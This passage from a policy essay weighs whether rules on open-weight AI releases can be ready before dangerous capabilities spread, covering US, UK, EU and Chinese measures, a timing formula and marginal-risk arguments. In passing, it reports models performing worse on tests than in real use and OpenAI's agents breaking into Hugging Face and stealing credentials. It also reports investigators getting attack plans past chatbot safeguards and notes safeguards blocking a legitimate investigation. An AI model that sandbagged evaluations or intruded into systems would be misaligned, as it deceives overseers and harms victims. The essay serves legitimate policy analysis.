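A binding federal law is still some way off. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were circulating a draft bill by early June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced it as the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Much of the argument has been about whether the bill should override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month.

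Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. More than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what Congress would do and suggested that the states might move faster. There was still no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

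More than two years after the NTIA told the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act, the administration has gone back to gathering evidence. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, promising to adopt internal controls and outside audits. On 4 October, he announced a task force to coordinate federal policy and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by early February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

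### The United Kingdom

Britain built technical expertise quickly because it did not need a law to do so. In April 2023, the government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are some of the best public evidence on the cyber abilities of open-weight models. But AISI depends on developers' cooperation, and it may have to wait for the public release of a Chinese open-weight model before testing it.

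In July 2024, the new Labour government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but its AI update of September 2026 listed no such bill. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took evidence from Hall in April and published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The report points out that Britain still has no legal framework for frontier AI safety. The committee identified ten gaps, including weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed and no power to halt deployment.

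The MPs want a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the powers they proposed, which include requiring independent checks of developers' safety claims and delaying or prohibiting deployment. If the power over deployment covered the publication of weights, this would be full pre-release oversight. But the committee accepts that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction.

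The Online Safety Act suggests how long such a regulator might take to set up. The government published its plans in April 2019, Parliament passed the law in October 2023, and the first main duties became enforceable in March 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator, already existed and started preparing years before the law passed, an advantage a new AI regulator would not have. But the Online Safety Act covers thousands of services and raises difficult questions about free speech. A law on a few dozen developers could be shorter and quicker to apply.

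A faster route may be to add powers to a bill already going through Parliament. In October 2026, the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it had introduced a year earlier. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical commentary, describes the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This could give AISI's testers the legal access they lack. To stop a dangerous release, ministers would also need the power to act on the test results and a way to make a foreign company comply.

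Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since acknowledged that the current approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). On 30 November he announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says AISI will publish proposed international standards for discussion. The government is showing more urgency than it did at the start of the year, but the announcement did not include a bill.

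### Steps that take days, months or years

Regulators act fastest when they already have the powers they need. The US Commerce Department acted against Fable three days after its launch, and Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek two days after asking its first questions. But a quick decision can depend on years of earlier work. The Italian authority was applying a regulation that the EU had proposed 13 years before, with staff who already knew how to use it.

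Governments can issue executive orders and set up testing institutes in months because neither needs a vote in the legislature. Ministers can give an institute money and staff, but they usually need a statute before they can force a company to hand over a model or stop it from publishing one. A later government can also undo an order easily, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's order on AI less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

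China has made binding rules almost as quickly. Its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. The government issued them as administrative measures, without passing a new statute. They mostly concern chatbot output and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, some of which must pass a security assessment. They do not cover a company that only puts its weights online for others to download, but they show that China could regulate such releases within months.

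Statutes take at least a year and often several. Staffing a regulator can take longer, because it has to compete with AI companies for specialists and keep them once they are trained. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's unit for evaluating models had 36 people a few days before the European Commission's enforcement powers began. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national authority would be its contact point. Those authorities deal mainly with uses of AI, so the delay matters less for decisions about release.

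A testing institute can be set up within months, but it can decline almost as fast. The US testing centre, CAISI, has lost capacity since it was founded. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent head, had lost staff and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration has also asked CAISI officials to report informally to the White House, which worries people who want the centre's findings to be independent, though others think it could bring more money and influence.

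British regulators say that a lack of money limits them more than the law does. In February 2026, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom gave evidence to a parliamentary committee, as Computer Weekly reported in *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the equality commission, said its budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a cut of 35%. The regulators thought existing law covered most discrimination by AI systems, but they had too few staff to look for it and mostly reacted to problems.

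This is convincing for harms that come from using AI, such as a biased recruitment tool, where an equality regulator already has the powers it needs and more inspectors would help. It does not apply to the publication of weights, because none of the three regulators can approve or refuse an AI product in advance, and a larger budget would not change that. Britain would need a new law to stop a release, but the government could provide funding before the law passed. Ofcom started hiring for online safety before Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act, and a government that did the same for AI could have testers ready when their powers took effect.

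## Calculating whether rules can be ready in time

To check Hall's claim that there is time to regulate, a government can compare two dates: when its rules will be ready, and when the first open-weight model with a dangerous capability will be. Let A be the date when a closed model first has the capability, L the open-weight lag, S the date when work on the rules starts, and B the build time. The rules are in time if

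S + B ≤ A + L

Suppose a government starts work in January 2027 and needs two years, so its rules will be ready in January 2029. If a closed model gains the capability in March 2028 and open-weight models lag six months behind, an open-weight model will be ready to publish in September 2028, four months before the rules are ready.

### How each term can be wrong

Officials will date A too late if their tests miss the capability. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) warns that a model that fails a test may succeed in a slightly different setting, or after its developer improves it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the evidence on AI risks for governments, found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that some did worse on tests than elsewhere. Officials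 can also date A too early, because test scores often overstate how useful a model is in practice.

Companies also use new models internally before they release them. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, pointed out that the American and British testing institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track models in internal use. A government may therefore learn of a capability months after A. Researchers usually measure the lag, L, from the closed model's release. If A is instead the date when the model first worked inside the company, L must also include the months of internal use.

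The lag between closed and open-weight models can be zero. In January 2024, Zuckerberg was proposing that Meta build AGI and publish it, in which case regulators might have had no earlier closed model to warn them. A thief who posted a closed model's weights online would have the same effect, and no rule on release would prevent that. Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights by December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

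Some capabilities might appear first in an open-weight model. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest general-purpose models, but they note that specialised biology models can take little computation to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth as much computation as GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A university could publish a dangerous biology model before any company had a closed equivalent.

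S is easy to set too early, because a government may promise to legislate well before work starts. An official who counted from the British government's promise of July 2024 would think more than two years of the build time had passed, although there is still no bill.

Officials will underestimate B if they forget that most bills fail, or if they stop counting when a law passes. Clymer and colleagues say that developers need over two years to prepare most safety practices, so a rule could become enforceable before companies could comply. But an emergency can shorten B, as it did for the Coronavirus Act.

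These errors can add up. A plan with five months to spare will end up a month late if A comes two months earlier than expected, the lag is a month shorter, and the rules take three months longer. A government should therefore not be reassured by a plan that only just passes the test.

### Advanced cyberattacks

A is September 2026, when OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent would be ready between January and April 2027. The table compares two measures begun in December 2026. One is a statute that takes five years, slightly less than the EU's AI Act took, and the other is an executive framework that takes two months, like the US testing scheme.

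| Measure | Ready | If the lag is 4 months | If the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year statute | December 2031 | 4 years 11 months late | 4 years 8 months late |
| Two-month framework | February 2027 | 1 month late | 2 months early |

For the statute to be ready in time, a legislature would have had to start between January and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Few legislators could have known then what the law would need to cover.

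The EU started early enough, since its rules on general-purpose models became enforceable at least five months before the projected open-weight model. But those rules don't require approval before release, so a government can pass the timing test with a law that would not stop the release. For Hall's argument, B has to be the time needed to build pre-release oversight, not to pass just any AI law.

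The two-month framework will be ready in time only if the lag is at least five months, and nobody will know the length of the lag until the model appears. If the government had started in September, when OpenAI announced the classification, the framework would have been ready in November, with two to five months to spare. The three-month delay was short, but it used up most or all of that margin.

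A framework like the American one would be voluntary, so even if it were ready in time, a developer that didn't want to wait could release its model anyway.

### Human-level AI

Hall's original argument was about AGI, whose date is much less certain. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2028, 20% in 2031, 30% in 2035 and 30% in 2045. The median is 2035, because the chance of AGI is 40% by 2031 and 70% by 2035. Suppose also that the rules take five years and that the developer publishes AGI as soon as it is ready, as Meta might have done, so L is zero.

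| Work starts | Rules ready | Late if AGI arrives in | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | January 2028 | None of these years | 0% |
| January 2024 | January 2029 | 2028 | 20% |
| January 2027 | January 2032 | 2028 or 2031 | 40% |
| January 2030 | January 2035 | 2028 or 2031 | 40% |
| January 2031 | January 2036 | 2028, 2031 or 2035 | 70% |

A government that starts in January 2027 will have its rules three years before the median date, but it will still be late in 40% of cases. A lag of a few months would help only if AGI arrived late in 2031.

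A government that works back from the median and starts in January 2030 is also late in 40% of cases. Waiting adds no risk in this simple forecast only because it gives AGI no chance of arriving between 2032 and 2034. A more realistic forecast would give every year some chance, so each year of delay would add to the risk.

Even a much later median would not justify delay if the early dates stayed just as likely. If the forecaster moved the 2035 date to 2060 and the 2045 date to 2100, the median would be 2060, but rules begun in January 2027 would still have a 40% chance of being late.

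The starting date matters as much as the forecast. If a government had started when Hall spoke in January 2024, it would have been late in 20% of cases, half the risk of starting in January 2027. A government that starts in January 2027 could get the same reduction by finishing the rules in two years instead of five, or if every possible arrival date were three years later. These changes have the same effect because the test only compares when the rules are finished with when AGI arrives. A government can't choose when AGI arrives, but it can choose when to start and has some influence over how long the work takes.

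### The adaptation buffer

The months before a capability reaches open weights are also useful for preparing defences. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Pilz and colleagues had earlier described a "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users.

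Pilz and colleagues explain why there is usually such an interval. Better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a given standard. For example, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more developers can afford to reproduce an existing capability, while the developers with the most money can build better models. New capabilities therefore tend to appear first at the largest developers and reach smaller ones later. Publishing the weights ends the interval at once, because nobody else has to train the model.

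Falling costs also limit what rules on release can achieve. Toner distinguishes controlling the frontier, where training requires enormous computing clusters, from controlling a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The fixed capability gets cheaper every year. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the authorities would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of it. She concludes that trying to permanently prevent a capability from spreading would be ineffective and a threat to freedom, but that delaying its spread is worthwhile. If she is right, even oversight that is ready in time can only postpone the spread of a dangerous capability, and the benefit depends on how people use the extra time.

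Toner suggests several uses for it. To prepare for cyberattacks, governments could help critical infrastructure operators rework their security, encourage companies to build defensive tools with the best available models, and plan for recovery from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. She is not an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list similar measures, including offline backups that let an organisation restore its systems without paying a ransom. They found little concrete evidence of how well most such measures work against AI-related harm.

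Only some of this work can be done in four to seven months. A company can give selected defenders early access to its model almost immediately, and a hospital can probably set up offline backups within that time. Replacing old software across a country's water and power companies would take much longer, as would developing a new vaccine. Projects this slow have to start before any closed model shows the capability.

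Toner counts the buffer from when people can clearly forecast the capability, which may be before any model has it. If tests give three months' warning and the open-weight lag is five months, defenders have eight months. If the government finds out two months after the capability appears, defenders have three. Governments can therefore lengthen the buffer by forecasting better as well as by delaying releases. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, and she called for work on defences to start. Nobody has measured the open-weight lag in biology, so it is unclear whether that buffer has now run out.

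A shorter lag gives defenders less time and leaves their models less far ahead of the ones attackers can download. Pilz and colleagues expect that better models could find flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker ones, but they note that this depends on the size of the lead and on the subject. In biology, even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Defenders in that field would benefit less from better AI and would need more time for screening and stockpiles.

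Clymer and colleagues use "adaptation lag" to mean that safety and governance measures trail behind fast-changing capabilities. For rules on release, the lag is roughly the amount by which S + B exceeds A + L, so the five-year cyber statute would lag by almost five years. In 2025 they thought that adaptation lag was arguably already a problem and would get worse if AI sped up its own development, since capabilities would arrive sooner while laws took as long as before. METR's finding that AI has probably accelerated research at Anthropic makes the problem more pressing. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments evaluate models in internal use to get earlier warning, and that governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly.

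Preparing defences is a partial alternative to controlling release. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They therefore want governments to also work on reducing the harm from a given amount of spread. This is a sensible precaution if rules on release may be years late. But Toner accepts that the buffer may prove too short, or the defences too hard to put in place. She also warns that a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving defenders no buffer.

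### The evidence dilemma

The timing test accounts for the harm from late rules but not the harm from bad ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve from month to month, while evidence about their effects takes longer to collect. Governments that act too early may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures that could become entrenched, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may have no protection when harm occurs. The first edition of their report, published in January 2025, had already warned that early measures might prove unnecessary, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress*.

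Governments have made both kinds of mistake, or similar ones. The EU bases its threshold for systemic risk on the computation used in training, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. The US government was still gathering evidence when GLM-5.3 came out, two years after the NTIA's study.

The EU's mistake is easier to correct because legislators can amend a law, while nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3. This favours acting early, as long as the rule does little damage in the meantime.

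The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that extraordinary interventions do so much damage that they need a correspondingly strong justification. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those limits were partly enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Published weights have no such bottleneck, so a serious attempt to stop people from copying them could be more intrusive and less effective.

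Bengio, Hinton and colleagues take the opposite view, writing that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation." They don't calculate this, but the invented AGI forecast can illustrate the calculation. Starting in January 2024 instead of January 2027 reduces the chance of being late from 40% to 20%. If being late would cause $1 billion of damage, the earlier start avoids an expected loss of $200 million, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

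Three more years of testing on CAISI's budget would cost $30 million and would easily be justified. A three-year ban on publishing useful models might not be, because the lost benefits could exceed $200 million. But if the possible damage were $100 billion, even a very expensive ban could be justified.

The evidence dilemma therefore applies much more to restrictions than to preparation. Governments can hire testers, draft powers and work on standards without stopping anyone from publishing a model. This work takes up much of the build time and produces some of the evidence that governments lack. If the danger turns out to be small, they will have wasted some money and officials' time. A new agency might look for reasons to use its powers, but legislators can limit this risk by specifying what evidence it needs to block a release.

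### Preparing for more than one forecast

Lawmakers can prepare early without restricting models too soon by writing rules that take effect only when AI reaches a certain capability. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose such policies, with strict requirements that apply automatically if AI advances quickly and relax if progress slows. People who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2060 could support the same law, since the second group would expect it to restrict nobody for decades. The law firm Wiggin noted in its summary of the 2025 International AI Safety Report that companies and governments were already developing early-warning systems that trigger safety measures when new evidence of risk appears.

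A trigger is useful only if the slow work is already done. With a lag of four to seven months, a law under which officials start writing standards only after a dangerous capability appears would be too late. The law would have to name the body that runs the tests, define which results count as dangerous, and give someone immediate power to delay a release. Because the tests can miss the capability, officials might also have to set the trigger well below the level that worries them.

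In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) argues that governance arrangements should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates. He draws on OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from a plateau to accelerating progress. The OECD did not assign probabilities to them because it thought the evidence was insufficient to rule any of them out. Xavier's paper is mainly about how public bodies use AI, but the reasoning also applies to rules on release.

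If the OECD is right not to assign probabilities, officials can't calculate a meaningful figure like the 40% in the AGI example, but they can still check their plans against each scenario. A statute that takes five years to prepare, begun in January 2027, would be ready for AGI in 2035 or 2045 but not in 2028 or 2031. Officials can therefore see that they also need something faster, even without knowing how likely the early dates are.

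A law that comes too late for one capability can still be in time for later ones, although the test can make regulation look all or nothing. Once one open-weight model with a given capability is public, blocking an equally capable one reduces the marginal risk very little, so for that capability a law that arrives even a month late is little better than no law. But the next models may be more dangerous. The five-year cyber statute would be much too late for an open-weight equivalent of Astra, but it would be ready for capabilities that closed models first show after about the summer of 2031.

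Regulation can also arrive in stages. Xavier expects effective regulation to depend less on one exhaustive statute than on several instruments that work together, such as evaluation standards, reporting duties and regular reviews. In the AGI example, a government that started work on three measures in January 2027 could have a voluntary testing scheme ready that March, a disclosure law in January 2028, and a power to block releases in January 2032. If AGI arrived in 2028, officials might have test results and the developer's own risk assessment, but they could not stop the release. That is far less than Hall asked for, though the information would help defenders prepare.

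## The case against making release wait for regulation

Critics argue that developers should not have to wait for rules, even where the rules could be ready in time. Some say that early rules will be wrong, or that a release rarely adds much danger. Others say that delay harms users and defenders too much, that foreign developers will publish anyway, or that regulation protects developers of closed models from competition. The argument about foreign developers can justify not waiting at all, but only when one of them is about to publish an equivalent model. The other arguments are good reasons to require waiting only for the most capable models and to keep the wait short.

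### Rules that are wrong or soon outdated

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. A government can change the course of a new technology cheaply but can't tell what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. A thorough motoring law based on that advice would have dealt with dust and missed road deaths.

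A rule on AI releases could easily go wrong in the same way. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act in Congress apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have passed that level by 20 October 2026, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. A release rule with this threshold would therefore have missed Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the open-weight models that have done best in tests of cyberattacks.

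Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, said at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2026 that a regulatory regime would strangle growth and be "obsolete 48 hours" after the process that produced it was complete, The Straits Times reported. In late September he again rejected a "top-down regulatory regime" applied uniformly across the industry, according to MeriTalk's *Cairncross*.

The complaint is fair for thresholds and lists of tests, but other parts of a law last much longer. A power to examine a model and delay its release doesn't depend on how developers build models. In June, the Commerce Department stopped Fable using export-control powers that weren't designed for chatbots. California defines catastrophic risk in deaths and dollars, which will mean the same in ten years. Legislators could put the lasting parts in a statute and let the testing body update the rest. However,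 broad powers leave a lot to officials' judgment, and the department never published the letter that stopped Fable.

Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, draws the opposite lesson from the speed of AI and argues that governments need quicker ways to govern it. A legislature that takes five years to write a rule and another five to amend it will always be behind, but that is a reason to change how it makes rules.

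Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out badly. A needless delay is easier to correct than a dangerous release, but laws can also become hard to change once companies and agencies have organised around them. His advice therefore favours rules with a review date. It does not support releasing an untested model just because the testing rules might be imperfect.

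### Whether a release adds any risk

A government that forbids a release should be able to show that it carries marginal risk, since otherwise the ban takes away benefits and prevents nothing. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They set out six steps for judging the risk of an open-weight model:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
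2. Estimate how large the risk already is without open-weight models.
3. Examine the existing defences against it.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

They found that most earlier studies of misuse had left out some of these steps. A study might show that a model could explain how to obtain a dangerous virus, for example, but not check whether the same explanation was on the internet. They concluded that the research was insufficient to show how much risk open-weight models added in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

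The US government reached a similar view. In January 2025, it introduced export controls on the weights of advanced models but exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, which criticises the exemption, quotes the Commerce Department's reasoning that the benefits of allowing publication "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" limits that judgement to the models of early 2025.

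The 2024 finding is out of date for cyberattacks. K3 has completed a simulated attack on a company network, and GLM-5.3 produced working attacks almost as often as Mythos in Anthropic's tests. An attacker with a search engine and the open-weight models of 2024 would have needed considerable skill to do the same. There is still little evidence of actual damage, since most of these results come from tests.

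The evidence that releasing open-weight models adds to biological risk is still weak. Zhang describes the tests OpenAI ran before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. But open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so OpenAI's release added little to what people could already download. The trial with novices that summer also found no clear benefit from AI in the laboratory.

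According to Kornbluh, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that investigators posing as would-be attackers had got workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each in under 12 hours. If safeguards on closed models are that easy to get past, an open-weight model without them adds less danger than one might think. However, people who misuse a closed model risk discovery, as happened to those whose accounts Anthropic banned. An open-weight model of equal ability still adds some danger because it removes that risk for the attacker.

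Researchers have mostly not made the comparison Kapoor and colleagues asked for. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues still considered it unclear how much more risk open-weight models would pose than closed ones. Three months later, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools. Governments therefore have little evidence of added risk in some areas, but this doesn't show that the risk is low.

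Judging each release only against the one before it can also hide a large cumulative increase in risk. Suppose each of ten successive open-weight models makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than its predecessor did. No single release looks alarming, but after the tenth, an attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start. Blocking only the tenth model would prevent only the last 10% increase. A government that wants to prevent the cumulative increase has to decide in advance what level of capability it will not allow, and apply that limit to the first model that reaches it.

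Marginal risk is therefore a good test for deciding which models should wait. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive testing before release, with an outside audit, for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed models. Models that match the best closed models would go through standard tests, and those well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. *Beyond the Binary* also recommends tiers based on assessed risk. Either scheme would leave most releases alone, but someone has to test a model before assigning it to a tier. A developer who cites marginal risk as a reason to release a model without testing is assuming what the tests would show.

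### Kimi K3 and the limits of one country's delay

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Within a day, it became the first Chinese model to top a widely watched ranking for web design and coding, displacing Anthropic's Fable 5, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security. Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* reported that K3 scored 57 on an index of general ability, three points below the best closed American model.

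American officials disagreed about how to respond. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning foreign companies that had copied American models through distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of doing so and of illegally acquiring Nvidia's most advanced chips. Techdirt (2026), a technology policy blog, doubted the more specific claim that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Fable 5, because Fable had been available for such a short time. Some officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models at all. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, took the other side, writing on 19 July that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

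Moonshot published the weights on 27 July anyway. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, note that the United States has no legal tools to regulate weights once they are public. Moonshot could have lost customers under a ban on business use, but someone planning an attack would have ignored the ban.

The episode supports a serious objection to Hall's argument. A country that makes its own developers wait gains nothing if developers elsewhere publish equivalent models first, and it may lose customers and influence to them. Something similar happened in June. The day after the United States restricted Fable, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could download it and run it anywhere, according to Lawfare. The restriction did not cause the release, since Z.AI could not have built the model in a day, but it made the model easier to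 market. By August, Chinese models handled close to 60% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, nearly three times their share in January.

How much this matters depends on how soon a rival catches up. In the earlier example of a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, publishing at once was worth 5 and a year of testing was worth 9. Suppose a foreign rival publishes an equivalent model, untested, six months into that year. People then get a year and a half of benefits, worth 15, but face the same expected loss of 15, for a net value of zero. If the chance of this is above about 44%, publishing at once is better.

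In the summer of 2026, a developer with an open-weight model no better than K3 faced a much higher chance than that. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 only about a month after K3's. Delaying a model that is level with its foreign rivals is therefore close to pointless, unless those rivals wait too. A developer with a model at the closed frontier has more time, because open-weight models take about four to seven months to catch up with closed ones at cyberattacks. A year of testing could outlast that lead, but a few weeks of testing would almost always finish before the lead ran out.

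Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should respond by developing safer open-weight models. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose models meet set standards of performance and safety. If the United States and China both had such models, he argues, each would give up similar things in an agreement, and China would have less reason to see American safety proposals as an attack on its industry. This could work only if the safety standard were strict. Otherwise the money would lead developers to publish dangerous capabilities sooner, while the two governments were still negotiating.

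China may also stop publishing its best models. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed requiring a licence to export the core technology of the most advanced models, including their weights. According to ChinaTalk, a model would qualify if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, if it had at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the world's top ten. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would meet the parameter threshold. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a somewhat narrower rule that applies only to models trained on data the government considers important. One reason the commerce ministry gave was misuse, including attacks on critical infrastructure by non-state groups.

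In its October piece *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS called China's draft AI export controls a potential shift in Beijing's embrace of open weights, though the shift could turn out to be minor. The ministry said that exports for open-source development could get automatic licences and go ahead on registration, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Weights that are already public would be exempt, which encourages developers to publish before the rule is final, as ChinaTalk points out. Shivam (2026) reported in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that public consultation ran until 15 November. An automatic licence involves no judgment about whether a model is safe, so the draft would let Beijing stop a release without committing it to test anything.

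Cheung and Wang expect China to adopt a tiered system in which developers publish basic models freely, frontier models go through a security review, and the most sensitive models stay inside the country. This resembles what many Western researchers recommend, though Beijing's idea of security includes political control. If China adopted such a system, the objection that others will publish anyway would be much weaker. Until then, one country acting alone cannot delay capabilities that foreign developers are already releasing.

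### What users and defenders lose

Three days before Moonshot published K3's weights, Nvidia issued a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face, and the total later reached nearly 150. Anthropic did not sign, but Google and OpenAI joined within days.

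The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers can't control weights once they are public. But it argues that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, that competition keeps prices down, and that customers can keep their data private and need not depend on a single supplier. It also claims that defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find and fix faults in an open-weight model that they could not see in a closed one.

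These benefits are real. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). The work on filtering training data described earlier also depended on researchers being able to retrain and attack models. On privacy, the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that a judge ordered OpenAI in January 2026 to hand over twenty million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. OpenAI could be made to do this because the records were on its servers, whereas a law firm that runs a model on its own computers keeps the records itself.

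However, most of these benefits don't require the newest model. A hospital can protect its patients' records just as well with a model from last year. A rule that delays the most capable releases leaves earlier models available, so users go without only one generation's improvement during the delay.

That loss is modest for a short delay but grows quickly. At AISI's estimated rate of progress in cyberattacks, the tasks open-weight models could handle would be about 14% shorter with an extra month's delay and about 83% shorter with an extra year's. If developers had to wait five years for a statute, open-weight models would stop being serious competitors to closed ones, so most of the benefits in the letter would shrink.

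#### The attack on Hugging Face

A delay is hardest to justify in cyber defence, because defenders may need the same abilities that make a model dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several of its internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attackers left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's staff wanted to use AI to work out from the log what had happened.

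The staff first tried leading closed models. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. They finished in hours what would normally have taken days, and neither the stolen credentials nor the attackers' data left the company. *When guardrails go wrong* points out that a closed model had carried out the attack and other closed models had failed to help, while an open model had completed the analysis.

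Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models, but its account is specific and plausible. GLM-5.2 had been public for only about a month, so a rule that held it back until August would have left Hugging Face with an older model, which might not have been good enough. Closed providers could instead approve security teams in advance and relax their safeguards for them. That would keep requests from being blocked, but Hugging Face would still have to send its most sensitive data to an outside provider during an attack.

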